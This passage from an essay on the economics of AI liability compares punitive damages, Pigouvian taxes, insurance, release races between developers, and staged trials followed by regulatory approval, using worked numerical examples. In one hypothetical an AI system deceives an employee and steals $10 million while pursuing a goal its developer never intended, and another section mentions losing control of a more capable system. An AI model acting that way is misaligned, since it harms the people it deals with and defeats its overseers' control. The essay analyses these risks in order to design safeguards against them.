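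*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns about this problem in the American terrorism insurance program, which it regards as a subsidy in practice, and cites evidence that the program has encouraged risk-taking. Allen proposes that government money cover only losses beyond what the industry's own money covers, so that developers and insurers still have something to lose. That helps, but with these figures the private money at stake would have to be many times larger to change the release date.

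The government could instead impose a Pigouvian tax equal to the firm's share of the expected harm. A total charge of $2 billion for immediate release, or $0.2 billion after a clean test, would have the same effect as a $100 billion liability that the firm could pay. Shavell recommends considering such taxes for judgment-proof firms. In his example, a firm with assets of $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. It could not pay the full damages, but it could pay a $10,000 tax.

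The charge requires the government to estimate the risk, a task that liability otherwise leaves to the firm. If the true risk is 2 percent and officials put it at 0.2 percent, they will charge only $0.2 billion for immediate release, and the firm will release immediately. Officials may also face pressure to keep the charge low, especially if other countries don't have one. Private insurers would have some of the same trouble estimating the risk, but would lose their own money if they charged too little.

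The law must also say in advance which losses the government covers. Allen points to Merck's insurers, who argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to the company's losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, was not settled until January 2024. An AI catastrophe might be harder to classify, since the same model could be running in thousands of companies and the cause might remain uncertain for years.

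Other remedies don't depend on what the firm owns. Regulators can forbid an untested release, though they need to know enough to set the right requirements. Under criminal law, the threat of prison may deter managers even when the firm's assets are small.

### Harm after which no court could collect

Some catastrophes would leave no court to award damages, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive them. Insurance and bonds can't help in these cases because they pay only after the event. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests making firms pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

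Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's harm. One economic argument for them is that some wrongdoers escape payment. If a polluter gets caught only half the time, doubling the damages makes its expected payment equal to the harm. Weil extends this reasoning to catastrophes for which the firm would always escape payment. Suppose an AI system tricks an employee and steals $10 million because it is pursuing a goal its developer never intended. If the same fault could have led a more capable system to cause a far larger disaster, the court would award the $10 million plus a payment for that risk.

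The extra payment is the expected uncollectible loss divided by the probability of a revealing accident. Suppose a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss for which no court could collect, and a 2 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. The expected uncollectible loss is $10 billion, so the extra payment is

$10 billion ÷ 0.02 = $500 billion.

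There is one catastrophe for every 20 revealing accidents, so each accident accounts for a twentieth of the $10 trillion, or $500 billion. If the firm keeps a quarter of the benefit, the alignment condition reduces the payment to $125 billion. The firm then expects to pay $2.5 billion for an immediate release, on top of ordinary damages. If a test would cut both risks by 90 percent, testing first saves the firm $2.25 billion, which is a quarter of what society saves from the lower risk of catastrophe.

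The payment is smaller if revealing accidents are more common.

| Probability of a revealing accident | Extra payment per accident | If C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2% | $500 billion | $125 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

Weil's proposal still requires insurance, because a developer with $50 billion would treat a payment of $125 billion as if it were $50 billion. He wants the law to require developers to have insurance before they train a system and before they release it, with coverage that increases with the system's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer that its plans were safe enough to cover at a price it could afford.

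A court would also need to estimate both probabilities. It might have some evidence about the smaller accidents, but very little about the catastrophe. If it thought there was one catastrophe for every 200 accidents instead of every 20, the payment would fall from $125 billion to $12.5 billion.

#### Suppressing the warnings

A serious objection is that the developer might prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it adds a filter that stops its system from stealing small sums but doesn't change the system's goals. If this halves the probability of a revealing accident, the firm's expected payment falls by $1.25 billion, but the chance of a $10 trillion loss is still 0.1 percent, and people are less likely to be warned of it. Like the carmaker in the earlier example, the firm would also have too little reason to do research that reduced only the larger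 risk.

Weil accepts that this is a potential problem. He replies that courts should award the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. Suppose measures that make the accidents 10 percent less likely typically make the catastrophe 5 percent less likely. The court would then award half the usual payment, or $62.5 billion. If the measures had no effect on the catastrophe, it would award nothing extra. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) relies on a similar connection in a model of competing developers and argues that liability can deter even existential disasters because they come from the same failures as smaller ones.

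This reply removes the incentive to choose the wrong safety measures but weakens the incentive to delay. With a payment of $62.5 billion, the firm expects to pay $1.25 billion for an immediate release instead of $2.5 billion, although the risk of catastrophe is the same. A single payment can't fully correct both decisions unless the two risks rise and fall together. An advance charge for the uncollectible risk would be more accurate for release dates, if someone could estimate that risk.

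Weil also concedes that his proposal would work poorly if developers expected few warning accidents. In the last row of the table, such an accident is no more likely than the catastrophe, and the developer would need $2.5 trillion to pay for a single warning accident.

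## Why the right liability for one firm fails when firms compete

The firm in the earlier examples could choose its release date without worrying that a rival would release first. Choi and colleagues add a second firm with a similar technology and find that two firms may race to release under a liability that would make a single firm wait.

### Adding a rival

Each firm now chooses between releasing immediately and running a private test first. If both are on the market, they split it equally, so each earns half the profit if its technology is safe and owes half the liability if it isn't.

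The first of the model's two new quantities is the share of the market that a safe first mover keeps when its rival arrives a period later. This share is more than half because early users supply data that improves the product, they dislike switching, and a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one. Nobody has a reliable figure for it, and Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright arguing that the advantage from user data can be weak.

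The other is the correlation between the two firms' risks. It is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the technologies are always either both safe or both unsafe. AI developers use similar methods, and many products are built on the same few models, so a flaw in one system may well exist in another. If λ is each technology's prior risk and ρ is the correlation, the probability that both technologies are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ). With a prior risk of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, this probability is 85.5 percent.

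With two firms, the aligned liability still keeps their joint profit proportional to society's gain. If each firm pays a quarter of the harm it causes and the two together receive a quarter of the benefit, their joint profit is a quarter of society's gain. A single manager running both firms would therefore choose the release dates that are best for society. But separate firms also care about how the joint profit is divided, and a firm that releases first takes customers from its rival without adding to the total.

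### The race to release

In the running example, the external benefit is 3, the harm is 40 and the liability is 10. Suppose the risk is 10 percent, the correlation is 0.5, a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, and the test is perfect. Releasing in the first period then brings society an expected benefit of 3.6 and an expected harm of 4, so both firms should wait.

A firm that releases alone expects to earn 0.9 in the first period and owe 1, a loss of 0.1. In return, if both technologies prove safe, it keeps 80 percent of the market in the second period instead of 50 percent. The extra share is worth 0.855 × 0.3, or about 0.26. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods.

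| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Wait | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Each firm profits more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and expect 0.42 each, although they would have expected 0.47 each if both had waited. Society's expected gain is 3.38 instead of 3.78. The firms race to the bottom even though each faces the liability that would be correct if it had no competitors.

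Proposition 4 of the paper gives the general rule for a perfect test. It compares the expected first-period loss from early release with the gain from pre-emption, meaning the gain from getting ahead of the rival:

- If the gain is larger than the loss, both firms release early.
- If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, there are two stable outcomes: both release early or both wait.
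- If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait.

A firm that releases alongside its rival serves only half the market, so it bears only half the expected loss. That loss is therefore less of a deterrent to early release when the rival is releasing early too. Choi and colleagues call this motive for releasing early the fear of missing out.

Raising the liability increases the loss without changing the gain from pre-emption.

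| Liability | Expected first-period loss | Gain from pre-emption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.26 | Both release early |
| 13 | 0.40 | 0.26 | Both release early or both wait |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.26 | Both wait |

The outcome changes at liabilities of about 11.6 and 14.1. Between them, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement to wait would hold in this range without enforcement, because neither firm could gain by breaking it. At a liability of 10, the agreement would not hold, and a firm that waited alone would halve its expected profit.

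*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes a recent case that fits this pattern. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going.

With the numbers above and a liability of 10, a race can happen only at risks between 9 and 13.5 percent. Below that range society wants immediate release, and above it the expected liability makes both firms wait. The range depends on how long a first mover keeps its advantage. If the second period counted five times as much as the first, a race could happen at risks up to about 26 percent.

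### Why not simply raise the liability

With a perfect test, society loses little from a liability of 15 when the risk is 10 percent. Both firms wait and then release only safe products, for which they owe nothing. Society loses more when the test is imperfect. Choi and colleagues don't work out this case for the running example, but putting the example's numbers into their payoff formulas, with a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies, gives the following results.

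| Prior risk | Better for society | Firms that owe 10 | Firms that owe 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both release now | Both release now | Both release now or both wait |
| 14% | Both wait for the test | Both release now or both wait | Both wait for the test |
| 30% | One firm releases after a clean test | One firm releases after a clean test | Nobody releases |

The higher liability improves matters only in the middle row. At a risk of 10 percent, it may lead both firms to wait, which would lower society's expected gain from 3.38 to 2.59. At 30 percent, society could expect to gain 0.4 from one firm's release after a clean test. A firm that owes 10 would expect to earn 0.1 from that release, but a firm that owes 15 would expect to lose 0.2, so it abandons the product. (Society wants only one release in this row because two products tested separately are more likely to include an unsafe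 one that passed.)

No other single amount would work at every risk either. A firm profits from pre-emption when both technologies are safe, but it pays the liability when its own is unsafe. As the risk rises, the profit becomes less likely and the payment more likely, so less extra liability is needed to cancel the gain. A regulator who knew the risk could choose the right amount for each technology, but the aligned liability was attractive partly because it could be set without knowing the risk.

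### Waiting for the other firm to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow to release. When their risks are correlated, a firm can learn about its own risk from the other's release, without releasing anything itself. If being first brings little advantage, each firm would rather wait for the other to release.

Suppose the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, the risk is 12.5 percent, and a first mover keeps only 55 percent of the market. The test catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies, and the liability is still 10. One firm's expected profits are then as follows.

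| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Wait | 0.39 | 0.21 |

Waiting is now more profitable whatever the rival does. If the rival releases, a firm that waits can watch the result, enter with 45 percent of the customers if the technology is safe, and avoid all liability if it is unsafe. Both firms therefore wait, and each expects a profit of 0.21, although each would expect 0.25 if both released. Society's expected gain is 1.7 instead of 2.0.

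Part of this loss comes from the assumption that test results stay private. When both firms wait, an unsafe technology is released if either firm's test misses the danger. If the firms had to publish failed tests, one failure would stop both. In this example, society's expected gain from waiting would rise from 1.7 to 3.3, above the 2.0 from immediate release. Publishing failures would help much less if both tests miss the same dangers, which is likely when firms use similar methods.

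Whether firms race or release too little early depends mainly on the first mover's advantage and the risk. Choi and colleagues solve a case with imperfect tests, partial correlation, a liability of only 1 and risks above 50 percent. They assume that when two outcomes are possible, firms settle on the more profitable one. At risks just above 50 percent, the main danger is a race. As the risk rises, the main danger becomes too little early release, and above about 73 percent competition no longer matters because no firm releases early. At a 60 percent risk, a race is possible if a first mover keeps more than three quarters of the market, while a smaller share can lead to too little early release.

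Correlation tends to worsen whichever problem exists. It makes the rival's release more informative, which encourages waiting. But it also makes it more likely that both technologies are safe, so a firm is more likely to face a competitor later and has more reason to release first. The effect of better tests is less simple, because both problems occur mostly at intermediate levels of test quality.

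These numbers are a poor guide to AI catastrophes, where the liability would be many times one period's profit and the risk would hopefully be far below 50 percent.

### When competition lowers prices

The model assumes that two firms divide the profit a single firm would have made. In most markets, they would also cut prices, which moves part of the profit to customers. The firms' share of the benefit then depends on how many are selling.

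Suppose a single seller earns 1 of a total benefit of 4, while two sellers together earn 0.6 and customers get the other 3.4. If the harm is 40, the aligned liability is a quarter of it, or 10, when one firm has the market, but 15 percent, or 6, when two firms share it. Nobody knows before release which will happen, because one firm's technology may prove unsafe and leave the market to the other firm. A single liability can therefore be right on average but not in both cases.

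Lower prices also affect whether firms race to release. In the example with the perfect test, price competition of this kind would lead one firm to release early and the other to wait, because two early sellers would earn too little to cover the risk. Society would be no better off, because the early firm would serve the whole market instead of half of it, and the expected harm would be the same as if both had released early. In an extension of their model, Choi and colleagues find that a small fall in profits makes races more common under some conditions and less common under others.

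### When a catastrophe hits the rival too

In these examples, a firm that waits bears none of the loss from its rival's catastrophe. Tan considers catastrophes that nobody can escape, such as losing control of a system more capable than people. Two players, which could be companies or countries, compete to deploy it, and the winner takes everything.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. A player then bears an expected loss of $100 billion whether it deploys first or lets its rival deploy. Because this loss doesn't affect the choice, deploying first is better if the system is worth more than about $11 billion. The table shows this threshold under different comparisons.

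| Loss to each player | To deploy before a rival does | To deploy if the rival never would | For deployment to benefit the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $11 billion | $122 billion | $233 billion |
| $10 trillion | $11 billion | $1.1 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

A larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race and only widens the range of values at which players deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

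This result depends on each player being sure that the other will deploy. If each would hold back as long as the other did, they would be choosing between deployment and no deployment, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. AI developers are probably in between, since they watch each other closely but don't know exactly what the others will do.

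Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player believes that its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, then deploying first seems to save it an expected $100 billion, so it would deploy even a system worth nothing. This motive grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the players most worried about the danger may hurry the most.

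Liability can restore the missing deterrent because it falls only on the player that deploys. Tan calculates that the leader must owe twice the loss each player would suffer, or $2 trillion in the example. This amount equals the total harm to the two players, so it is not punitive. It also agrees with the alignment condition, because the winner in this model keeps the whole benefit.

But the leader also suffers its own $1 trillion loss. If its rival would never deploy, a liability of $2 trillion would make the leader face a loss of $3 trillion when the total harm is $2 trillion, so a liability of $1 trillion would be enough. So the correct amount depends on what the leader expected its rival to do, which is again something a court can't observe.

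Tan accepts that nobody could post $2 trillion in escrow or through catastrophe bonds, and treats the figure as something to move toward. Even a smaller liability raises the value at which the leader deploys, but a player that expects to lose everything by coming second may be willing to pay it.

### A tax equal to the harm

Qi separates the effect of harm that firms don't pay for from the effect of pre-emption, which is releasing early to beat a rival. In this model, each firm's product gets better and safer the longer the firm works on it, and the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. The table gives the results of a numerical example, in arbitrary units of time and welfare.

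| | Release time | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Credible agreement to wait | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Best quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |

The tax makes the firms pay for all the harm, yet they still release less than a third of the way to the best date. The tax closes about half of the welfare gap. In the same example, a single firm that pays the tax releases at about 2.5, close to the best time, so pre-emption causes nearly all of the remaining shortfall in delay. An agreement to wait does better than the tax, even though the firms still ignore the harm, because in this example a firm with no rival would keep improving its product for almost as long as society wants.

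The example probably exaggerates how long firms would wait if left alone, because in it the same work makes the product both more valuable and safer. A developer has less reason to wait if it has finished a profitable product and needs another year only for safety tests.

Qi also argues that compulsory waiting periods backfire, but the equations don't support this. Qi's reasoning is that if firms have to stop improving a product once they announce it, they will announce it earlier to keep their place in the queue, and so release worse products on the same date. But a waiting period reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so firms should announce when they would otherwise have released, and the public would get the same product later. A waiting period that freezes development may still be wasteful, but this model gives no reason to think it makes products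 more dangerous.

More competitors also lead to earlier release. Adding a third firm to the example would move release from 0.38 to about 0.17. This assumes that the first firm to release still gets 70 percent of the market however many rivals it has, which leaves less for each follower. If extra competitors reduced the first firm's share, the effect would be weaker and might reverse.

Evidence from actual releases doesn't yet show how strong pre-emption is. Qi points out that several leading developers released models within days of one another in November 2025, as the theory predicts. But they might have done so because they had bought similar chips at similar times, and a cluster of releases doesn't show that any model came out too early.

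### When competition makes firms safer

Competition has a different effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where the firms' products are already on sale. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competition leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

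The provider may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it negotiates fees with each agency separately and recovers only part of what the work is worth to them. The agencies would gain by paying for more of this work together, but separate negotiations don't bring this about.

In this model, how a given liability is split between the provider and the agencies affects neither their profits nor their safety spending, because the provider can pass its share on in its fees. If a law moves $100 a month of expected accident costs from an agency to the provider, the provider raises its fee by $100 a month.

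This conclusion doesn't carry over to catastrophes, which the paper leaves out. A travel agency could never pay for one, so making the provider liable would create a new cost rather than shift one from the agency. The provider might pass some of this cost on to its customers, in which case liability would delay its release less. The model also has no release date, so firms can't gain by releasing early. Its results are therefore compatible with those of the race models. Competition can improve safety where customers notice accidents and bear their cost, and harm it where the first firm to release wins the prize.

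### Making it less valuable to be first

Choi and colleagues recommend using liability to align the firms' joint profit with society's interests, and using other policies to stop the race. Two of these policies address the causes of the race, which are the first mover's advantage and the similarity between technologies.

#### Open-weight models

Choi and colleagues suggest that public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would give customers a cheap alternative and so weaken the first mover's hold on the market. In the example with the perfect test and a liability of 10, this support would have to remove most of the first mover's advantage. The first mover's share would have to fall from 80 percent to below 62 percent before waiting became a stable outcome, and to below 56 percent to rule out a race.

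Open models could also speed up the race. Qi argues that a leader who expects a rival to release a free alternative will hurry to make money before it arrives. Qi leaves open whether society gains on balance. An open model that is already available probably does more to slow a race than one everyone expects next year. The main drawback of open models is that developers can't withdraw them once others have copied them, but all the calculations above assume that they can.

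#### Access to computing power and data

Giving academic researchers computing power and data, for example through America's National AI Research Resource, could make approaches to AI more varied and their risks less correlated, but this would do little to stop the race in the example. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0, the gain from pre-emption would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24, still far above the 0.1 loss from early release. The gain changes little because, when the risk is low, both technologies are probably safe whether or not their risks are linked.

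Variety also makes it more likely that one technology will be available if the other proves unsafe. If both firms wait, this would raise society's expected gain from 3.78 to 3.96. That makes broader access a reasonable policy, but a legislature shouldn't count on it to change release dates.

#### Sharing the prize

Tan suggests a windfall clause, under which the winner shares exceptionally large profits. In the example with the $1 trillion losses, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize for the race to match what is best for the two players together. The required share rises with the size of the possible catastrophe. Sharing doesn't change the firms' joint profit, so it works well alongside the aligned liability. But firms that split their profits almost equally have little reason to compete on price or quality, and competition authorities would have good grounds to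 object.

Monitoring could also help, because a developer that can verify that its rival is a year behind knows it has time to test. Tan warns that the same information could lead developers to rush when the rival gets close, and so recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

#### Direct regulation

The remaining option is to forbid early release. Choi and colleagues think that rules based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified because governments have few ways to change the causes of a race. In the example with the perfect test, requiring both firms to test before release would raise society's expected gain by 0.4 and each firm's expected profit by 0.05, so the firms should welcome the rule.

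The same rule would do harm at lower risks. At a risk of 8 percent, immediate release is best for society, and compulsory testing would leave society worse off by 0.48. Whoever approves releases therefore needs a good estimate of the risk.

Raising liability may not help if only one country does it. Suppose one of the two firms is abroad and owes nothing for a catastrophe, so it releases immediately. If the domestic firm owes 10, it will also release immediately. Raising its liability to 15 would make it wait, but the foreign firm would then serve the whole market with an untested product, and society's expected gain would still be 3.38. Choi and colleagues therefore conclude that preventing a global race may require cooperation between the United States and China, similar to Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons.

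## When the firm and the public disagree about the risk

Nearly all the calculations so far assume that the firm and the public agree on the probability of a catastrophe. For AI, even experts disagree widely. Oxford Law Blogs cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 percent, but a tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more.

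Disagreement matters because liability affects a firm's decision to release a technology only through what the firm expects to pay. If the risk is 20 percent and the firm believes it is 5 percent, the firm expects to pay a quarter of the right amount, even if a court would later measure the harm accurately.

### Correcting for optimism

In the running example (C = 3, D = 40 and an 80 percent test), the aligned liability is 10. The table shows what happens if society puts the risk at 20 percent and the firm puts it at 5 percent.

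| | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Firm with L = 10 | +1.40 | +0.85 | 0 |
| Firm with L = 47.5 | −0.475 | +0.475 | 0 |

If the liability is 10, the firm releases immediately, which by society's estimate is 3.2 worse than testing first. Raising the liability to 47.5 makes the firm's payoffs proportional to society's again, so the firm tests first.

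The figure of 47.5 comes from the odds of a catastrophe, which are the probability that the technology is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. A risk of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, and a risk of 5 percent means odds of about 0.053. Each of the firm's thresholds depends on its odds multiplied by its liability, so if the firm's odds are too low, the liability has to be higher by the same factor:

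L = D/(1 + C) × (society's odds ÷ firm's odds) = 10 × 4.75 = 47.5.

The factor is 4.75 rather than 4 because an optimistic firm underestimates its chance of paying damages and also overestimates its chance of earning profits.

The corrected liability is more than the whole harm of 40, so it amounts to punitive damages. But the optimistic firm would make the right choice, which is to test the technology, at any liability between about 24 and 95. Full liability of 40 falls in that range, although it would lead a well-informed firm to shelve the technology.

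| Firm's estimate of the risk | Corrected liability | Liabilities at which the firm tests first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| 10% | 22.5 | 11 to 45 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 24 to 95 |
| 1% | 247.5 | 124 to 495 |

No single liability makes both the 20 percent firm and the 5 percent firm test first, and no liability, however large, will deter a firm that is certain its technology is safe. The correction also requires an estimate of the risk, which the aligned liability does not.

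#### If the firm is right

The correction assumes that society's estimate is more accurate than the firm's. If the risk really is 5 percent, society gains 5.6 from immediate release and 3.4 from testing first, so a liability of 47.5 leaves society 2.2 worse off. An official who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would put the risk at 12.5 percent and still want the test, because society prefers testing at any risk above 11 percent.

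There is also reason to suspect that the firm, not the public, is wrong, because even if developers estimate risks correctly on average, the first to release is likely to be among the most optimistic.

### Charging for harm when beliefs differ

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyze disagreement between the firm and the public about risk in detail in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that even winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, are divided over the risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn of its dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown.

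The model has one developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period the developer can sell its product to everyone or to a limited number of people as a trial. In the second it can sell to everyone or withdraw the product. Harm to the public increases with the number of users.

Suppose the state charges the developer for all the harm the public actually suffers. If everyone agrees about the risk, the developer's payoff then differs from society's only by a constant, so the developer chooses the right size of trial and withdraws the product when it should.

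Full liability is right in this model because the developer charges each household everything the product is worth to it. Customers keep none of the benefit, so C is 0 and the alignment condition gives L = D. If customers kept three quarters of the benefit, as in the running example, full liability would be four times too high for a developer with accurate beliefs. A firm in that example that put the risk at about 6 percent when it was really 20 percent would behave correctly under full liability, but only because its optimism would offset the excessive charge.

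When beliefs differ, charging for actual harm gives the developer a payoff equal to

society's payoff + (harm society expects − harm the developer expects).

Suppose a product is worth $10 billion, society expects it to do $12 billion of harm, and the developer expects $3 billion. Society expects a net loss of $2 billion from the release, but the developer goes ahead because it expects a net gain of $7 billion.

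#### Charging for expected harm

The state could instead charge the developer a Pigouvian tax based on the state's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's. In the running example, the tax would be the firm's quarter of the expected harm, which is 2 for immediate release and about 0.48 for release after a clean test. A firm that puts the risk at 5 percent expects to lose 0.1 by releasing now and to gain 0.49 by testing, so it tests. Compulsory insurance would have a similar effect if the insurer shared society's view of the risk, because the premium would reflect the insurer's estimate.

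Guerreiro and colleagues show that this charge still isn't quite enough. If the developer suffers from the harm, the charge has to make up for the developer giving too little weight to its own losses. Even if it doesn't, an optimistic developer runs too large a trial because it expects good results and so overestimates their value.

Suppose that 100 million people might use a product, and that a trial with 10 million of them would certainly show whether it was acceptable. Smaller trials may show nothing. One with 2.5 million people has a 50 percent chance of producing an answer, and one with 100,000 has a 10 percent chance. Society expects a net loss of $100 from each person in the trial and values the answer at $1 billion.

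| People in the trial | Expected value of the answer | Expected loss from the trial | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| 2.5 million | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| 10 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 |

The best trial has 2.5 million people. A developer that bore the full $100 per person but thought the answer was worth $2 billion would choose a trial of 10 million, and society would gain nothing from it.

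To correct this, the state would have to charge more for the trial, by an amount that depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. The developer has no reason to reveal that estimate. In the running example, a firm that admits to a 5 percent estimate owes 47.5 for a catastrophe and expects a profit of 0.475. If it claims an estimate of 20 percent, it owes only 10, releases immediately and expects a profit of 1.4. If the state relied on firms' reported estimates, firms would therefore overstate the risk and release with little caution.

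### A limited trial followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the release directly, in two stages:

1. The regulator allows full release if, by its own estimate, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise it limits the number of people who can use the product in a trial.
2. After seeing the results, the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

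In the example, the regulator would cap the trial at 2.5 million people. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the public, so all of them would run the largest trial allowed, and the regulator wouldn't need to know how optimistic each one was. The cap also works if the developer can't pay for the harm.

The second stage matters as much as the first. In the running example, if society puts the risk at 40 percent, nobody should release the technology, even after a clean test. A firm that owes 10 and puts the risk at 5 percent would expect to gain 0.85 from testing and then releasing the technology, so requiring only the test wouldn't stop the firm from releasing it.

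| Policy | Needs the public's estimate of the risk | Needs the firm's estimate | Works on an optimistic firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for actual harm | No | No | No |
| Liability corrected for optimism | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the firm sees no risk |
| Charge for expected harm | Yes | Only to get the trial size right | Mostly |
| Limited trial, then approval | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows are more similar than they look. Guerreiro and colleagues find that even a simple tax per user produces the right decision in the second period. The regulator sets it at zero if the product should stay on the market, and high enough to take all the revenue if it shouldn't. They also describe a more complicated tax that produces the right trial size by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chooses a different one, which is effectively a limit on users.

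#### What the regulator has to know

The regulator must still estimate the benefit to users, the probability and size of the harm, and how much a trial of each size would reveal. If its estimate of the risk is wrong, its approvals will be wrong too. The proof that the policy is optimal doesn't cover this case because it uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome.

The policy can't make a developer release a technology, so a developer that is more worried than the regulator can stay out of the market. That is a loss if the developer is too cautious, but it may be a useful safeguard if the developer has noticed a risk that the regulator missed.

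Limited trials are already common in some fields. More than 50 financial regulators have set up sandboxes, where firms test new products on a few customers under supervision, and American and German authorities run similar programs for self-driving cars. In AI, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This example shows that a developer will sometimes limit a release without being ordered to, but it doesn't show that the developer will choose the right limit.

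Loans and cars suit this approach because a small trial can do only a little damage. The model assumes the same about AI. That assumption is doubtful for a system that could help a single user build a weapon, and Gans's argument for small experiments has the same problem. For such a system, the useful tests are those that expose no one outside the laboratory to risk, and the regulator mainly has to decide whether the results are good enough.

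The model also covers products that harm their users in ways the users don't notice, such as a chatbot that weakens their memory. The developer can charge more than such a product is worth, which widens the gap between the developer's interests and society's. C is then negative, so the aligned liability is more than the harm, as with a product that hurts bystanders. The two-stage policy still works in the model, provided the regulator notices the harm that users miss.

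### How the paper's conclusions changed

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have changed their paper's conclusions since 2023, so readers may find it cited in favor of quite different policies. In the first version (2023), they assumed that the developer and the public agreed about the risk. The developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm, and more novel algorithms were both more useful and more uncertain.

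Under those assumptions, testing and approval alone weren't enough, since a developer that didn't pay for harm would still build something too risky. Full liability was enough if the developer could pay. If it could pay no more than its revenue, the paper favored combining compulsory testing with liability. This gave the best result whenever a test was worthwhile. Its only drawback was delaying algorithms safe enough to release at once, which the paper considered minor because a trial usually takes up little of a product's life.

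The September 2024 revision introduced disagreement about the risk. Charging developers for the actual damage no longer worked, because an optimistic developer had to pay more than the damage, and how much more depended on its private beliefs. Testing and approval became the recommended policy, but only as second best, since developers could still choose the wrong degree of novelty. The regulator could threaten to reject every algorithm that was too novel, but developers wouldn't believe the threat, because rejecting a useful algorithm once it has been built makes society worse off.

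The March 2025 version dropped the choice of novelty, and the two-stage policy then achieved the best possible result. The 2026 version keeps this conclusion.

The early argument for liability therefore still stands, because the later versions leave out the decision liability was meant to improve, which is what the developer builds next. The 2026 result applies to a model that already exists. But a regulator that only approves or rejects finished models gives the developer too little reason to choose a safer design. An optimistic developer will respond less to liability than it should, but it will usually respond somewhat.

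### Shavell's four criteria

The choice between making firms pay for harm and regulating them in advance is much older than AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine which works better:

- whether firms or officials know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay for the harm
- whether firms might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

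#### Who knows more

A firm usually knows its product better than any official does, and liability lets it act on that knowledge without having to explain it to anyone. This is a strong argument for liability in most industries. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited, and courts can enforce payment.

AI developers have the models, the test results and most of the specialists, but they can still misjudge the risk. An official who hears a developer estimate it at 5 percent can't easily tell whether the estimate reflects expertise or hope. The official could partly check this by comparing the developer's earlier predictions about smaller failures with what happened.

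Liability can also reduce what firms know. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to do both. This can't happen in Choi and colleagues' model, because a firm that is certain to pay for a catastrophe always benefits from finding the danger beforehand. In practice, a memo describing a danger may win the victims' case, so a firm that thinks it might otherwise escape payment has a reason not to write it.

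Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. But Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts also need the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly before anyone is hurt. On this criterion, the case for liability is weaker for AI than for most products.

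#### Whether the firm could pay

The largest catastrophes would cost far more than any developer owns, so this criterion favors regulation. It favors regulation less strongly if the aligned liability is only a small share of the harm.

#### Whether the firm might escape a lawsuit

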